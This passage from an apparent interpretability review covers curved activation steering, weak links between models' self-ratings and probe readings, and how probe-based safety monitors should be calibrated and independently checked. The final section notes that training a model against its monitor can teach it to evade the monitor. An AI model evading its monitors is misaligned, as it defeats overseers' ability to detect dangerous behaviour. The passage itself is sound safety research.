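On weekdays and letters, the line and the curve often failed to move the model to the target, so a tie between them is weak evidence about which route is better. This explanation is weaker for months and ages, where both always reached the target, though the model gave it a probability of only 13 to 14 percent. The learned path moved the model more strongly, but it replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the line and the curve changed only 64 components. That difference, rather than the path's shape, may explain its advantage. It is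 unresolved why the fitted curve helped in one study but not in the other.

Curved steering should help more for concepts whose manifolds bend more. If the seven weekdays lie evenly on a circle, the straight line between neighbouring days misses the circle by only 10 percent of the radius at its midpoint, while the line between days three apart misses by 78 percent. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers between personas, found that straight and curved paths nearly coincide where the manifold is locally flat. In the simulations in *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026), the advantage of curved steering grew with curvature, and at high curvature the steered points strayed about a third as far from the data as they did with straight steering. A small correction may need only a short step along a gently bent arc, which doesn't require a fitted curve.

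A smooth curve may also pass through activations that don't represent anything in the model. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the weekday circle in equal steps. At layer 28 the output changed fairly smoothly, as in the manifold-steering study. At layer 2 the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, so the circle behaved more like seven separate states.

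The next experiments tested whether anything occupied the gaps between neighbouring days on the circle. Clock times such as 11 pm shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle instead of into the gap.

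Weekdays are discrete, so this result may not apply to continuous quantities such as doses or ages, which Gupta and colleagues left for later work. A researcher who fits a danger curve at 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 milligrams should check that messages with doses in between produce activations near the curve, and that steering an early layer to points on the curve between the fitted doses produces replies of intermediate urgency.

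### Asking the model instead

Asking a model for a number is simpler than fitting a probe. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared the two methods in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and had each model hold 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9. They read the probe over the reply that preceded the question and again at the start of the model's answer.

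The ratings were only weakly related to the earlier readings. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average while the probe readings fell. Where a rating and the earlier reading were positively and significantly related, the reading explained only 2.0 percent of the variance in ratings. The reading taken after the question explained 13.6 percent.

Asking the question typically shifted the probe reading by 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as far, so the effect isn't specific to questions about feelings. The closer match after the question may also arise partly because the activation there already encodes the number the model is about to give.

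The ratings depend to some extent on the probed directions. Steering along these directions changed ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. But in the two models where the researchers also tried 20 random directions, only four of eight probe directions had a larger effect than every random one.

The ratings were also not specific to the state being rated. A rating was most strongly associated with its own state's probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. A model's rating of itself was almost as closely related to its rating of the user as to its rating of "the assistant". Larger models were no better at reporting the specific state they were asked about.

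These probes may measure the emotion a reply expresses rather than an internal state separate from the text. But a rating that doesn't follow the tone of the model's last reply is a poor measure of both the expressed emotion and any internal state. Stated confidence has better support, since patching in Gemma 3 27B traced part of it to a signal the model computes before it is asked for a rating. A researcher who wants both a probe reading and a rating should take the probe reading first, then ask for the rating in a copy of the conversation.

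### What a monitor needs beyond a good probe

A monitor can be useful even if the model doesn't act on the quantity being read, just as a barometer helps forecast rain without causing it. But if the model's behaviour depends on something else, the reading may stay low when the behaviour becomes dangerous in a new situation. Causal tests make that failure less likely, but the monitor itself still needs to be tested.

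Operators should set the monitor's threshold using inputs like those it will receive, including long conversations and harmless messages that sound alarming. Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires many examples. If the target is one false alarm per 1,000 harmless conversations, a test on 10,000 harmless conversations should produce about ten false alarms, give or take three, so the measured rate could easily be off by a third.

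People who use a probe as a monitor also need to know its error at the top of the scale, where severe cases are scarce and a linear probe compresses its readings if the model represents the quantity along a curve. If a monitor detects all 60 severe overdoses in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 5 percent. High accuracy on thousands of mild cases doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

Recalibration should happen on a schedule as well as after every model update, because the topics users write about may change. Stored test messages don't reflect such changes, so each check also needs a fresh sample of real conversations.

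An independent check should not rely on the same activations or the same labels. For overdoses, doctors could review a random sample of conversations, including ones with low probe readings, because reviewing only flagged conversations would never reveal a miss. A separate model that reads the text can help, but its errors may overlap with the probe's. If each misses 20 percent of dangerous cases, both miss 4 percent when their misses are independent and 12 percent when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Training a model against its monitor can also teach it to evade the monitor instead of behaving better.

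Developers have published more about yes-or-no probes than about graded ones. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their tests informed the misuse probes deployed in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compares the models' numeric ratings of their own sentiment with readings from emotion probes. According to Martorell and Bianchi, the correlations were moderate at most, and Anthropic read the probes only after asking the question.
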